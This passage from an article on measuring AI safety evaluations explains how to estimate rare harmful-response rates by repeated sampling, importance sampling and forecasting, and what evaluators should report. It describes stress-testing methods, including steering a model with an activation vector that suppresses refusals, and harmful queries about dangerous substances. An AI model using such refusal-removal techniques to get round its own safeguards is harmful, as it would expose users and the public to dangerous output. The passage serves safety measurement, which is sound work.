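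Runs of a single prompt can also be correlated, for example if they share files or a temporary server fault. Broadwater treats runs as independent but warns that any such correlation would make the uncertainty estimates too low. Spreading runs over several days and servers reduces the chance that one temporary fault affects them all.

### Measuring failures that rarely appear

Even very low failure rates matter when a model has millions of users. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million queries will do so about once a day if it receives a million queries a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single run can miss. The researchers gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them, and sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1.0. The table shows the share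 of requests with at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B did, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

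Some of these failures may be judging errors, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of requests. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge makes fewer errors than that on Olmo's responses, but the other models may write more borderline answers.

Sampling every request 10,000 times is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which estimates a rare event by making it more common and then correcting for the change:

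1. Create a less safe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes refusals less likely.
2. Sample responses from this version and have a judge label them.
3. Weight each harmful response by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the less safe version.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of responses.

In symbols, the estimate is

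$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i\,\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if response $x_i$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. For a simplified example, say the unsafe version gives harmful answers in one run out of ten, and each is 1,000 times less probable in the original model. Among 500 responses, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000, though 500 runs of the original model would probably have shown no failures at all.

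The method matched estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Its main weakness is that the unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the unsafe version almost never produces one kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and the evaluator may see no sign of a problem.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this risk in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training the altered model to make the event more common without moving too far from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in ten million on the smaller model, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated attempts.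 The largest reported efficiency gain over plain sampling, more than 800-fold on average, was for events defined by particular tokens in the output. Such events are easy to verify but much simpler than an agent deleting a database.

Other methods leave the model unchanged. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal state to identify partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the failure, and periodically shifts sampling towards them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applies importance sampling to the prompts, testing more of those where failures are common and correcting for the uneven selection. An outside evaluator could use this second method without access to the model's internals.

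These methods are hard to compare because plain sampling usually estimates the probability of a very rare event as exactly zero, which gives an infinite error on a logarithmic scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite in this case and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

### Forecasting from a small test

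A developer may also want to know how bad the worst query will be among 100,000 when there is time to test only 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this by extending the pattern among the riskiest queries in the small test. They measure the probability $p$ that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

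$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger values of $n$.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the behaviour in 0.1% of runs, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so in 1%. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line holds, it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should produce the behaviour in about 4.6% of runs, and the riskiest in 100,000 in about 13%.

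Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In a test that used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the figure was 86%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

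Across all settings, the worst-query forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, such as a particular statement of how to make chlorine gas, because the researchers could calculate it without sampling. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

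The method requires the small test to contain the same kinds of query as real use. Attackers can change their approach after a refusal, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the original test. Developers can use the method to identify failures that are likely to appear after release, but it is too imprecise to certify that a failure rate is below a particular limit.

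### Fixed seeds and repeated sampling

Some evaluators fix the random seed or set the temperature to zero to make a test reproducible. Repeating the test this way adds no information about how often the model refuses, because ten researchers who reproduce a refusal have ten copies of one sample.

A fixed seed is still useful for investigating a particular failure or checking that a change to the test software hasn't altered the results. But even at temperature zero, it doesn't always reproduce an output, as Blackwell, Barry and Cohn note in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024). Saving the full output is more dependable because other researchers can examine it without generating it again.

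An evaluator needs many runs with different seeds, at the temperature the product uses, to estimate what users will experience. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can bias the estimate. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Yes" in 40% of runs and "No" in 60%, and helps only when it begins with "Yes". Greedy decoding would always choose "No", so a model that helps in 40% of real conversations would appear to refuse every time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this reason, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. For questions answered in a single token, evaluators can read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling. That doesn't work for a model that reasons before it answers, because the answer's probability depends on which trace the model writes.

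Evaluators can use a published list of seeds to make each run easier to repeat, and still estimate the distribution from all the runs together.

### What official guidance asks for

Error bars were rare in language model evaluation when Miller wrote in 2024. Meta's Llama 3 technical report was an exception, but Miller argued that some of its intervals were too narrow because they ignored groups of related questions, and that others were too wide. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper about agent benchmarks, still reports its main results without error bars and cites the cost of model access as the reason for not running more seeds.

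*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most direct official advice. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. The document tells evaluators to run several trials per item, document the number, report standard errors or intervals, and keep full logs from both the model and the judge. It does not recommend a particular number of trials, which is reasonable because the right number depends heavily on the purpose.

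But the document mainly covers capability tests. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways and tests of safeguards, including automated refusal tests. Official guidance on repeated runs is therefore least specific for these evaluations, where a rare failure could matter most.

NIST has drafted similar guidance for automated benchmarks, titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It accepted comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who include Rabanser and Kapoor, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They run each task five times and ask evaluators to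 report how much each task's results vary, as well as the average.

Five runs are enough to reveal many unstable tasks, but not to rule out rare failures. A practical plan is to run a broad set of prompts a few times each and a smaller set hundreds of times, choosing the smaller set in advance by how severe a failure would be. The evaluator can also rerun prompts that gave mixed results, but should estimate their failure rates from the new runs alone. Some prompts fail in the initial runs by chance, so including those runs would exaggerate the rates.

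### What to report

For the earlier example of 200 prompts with five runs each, a useful headline would be "20.0% unsafe responses, 95% interval 16.1% to 23.9%, 200 prompts, 5 runs each". The full report should also include:

- The exact model version, provider, date, system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and token limit, along with the seeds if the evaluator could set them.
- The number of prompts, how the evaluator chose them, which ones are related, and how many runs each received. If some runs crashed or timed out, the report should give their number and explain how they affected the score.
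- An interval for every average and every comparison, with the method used to calculate it. The report should state whether the interval applies only to these prompts or to a wider population.
- The number of failures and runs for each prompt, including prompts with no failures, and an upper limit for any prompt that the evaluator describes as safe.
- The judge's model version and instructions, how often it changes its label for the same output, and how often it disagrees with people, with false alarms and missed failures listed separately.
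- Every complete output, including the reasoning trace and tool calls where the provider makes them available, together with the judge's label. If the outputs are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can keep them in a secure archive for auditors.
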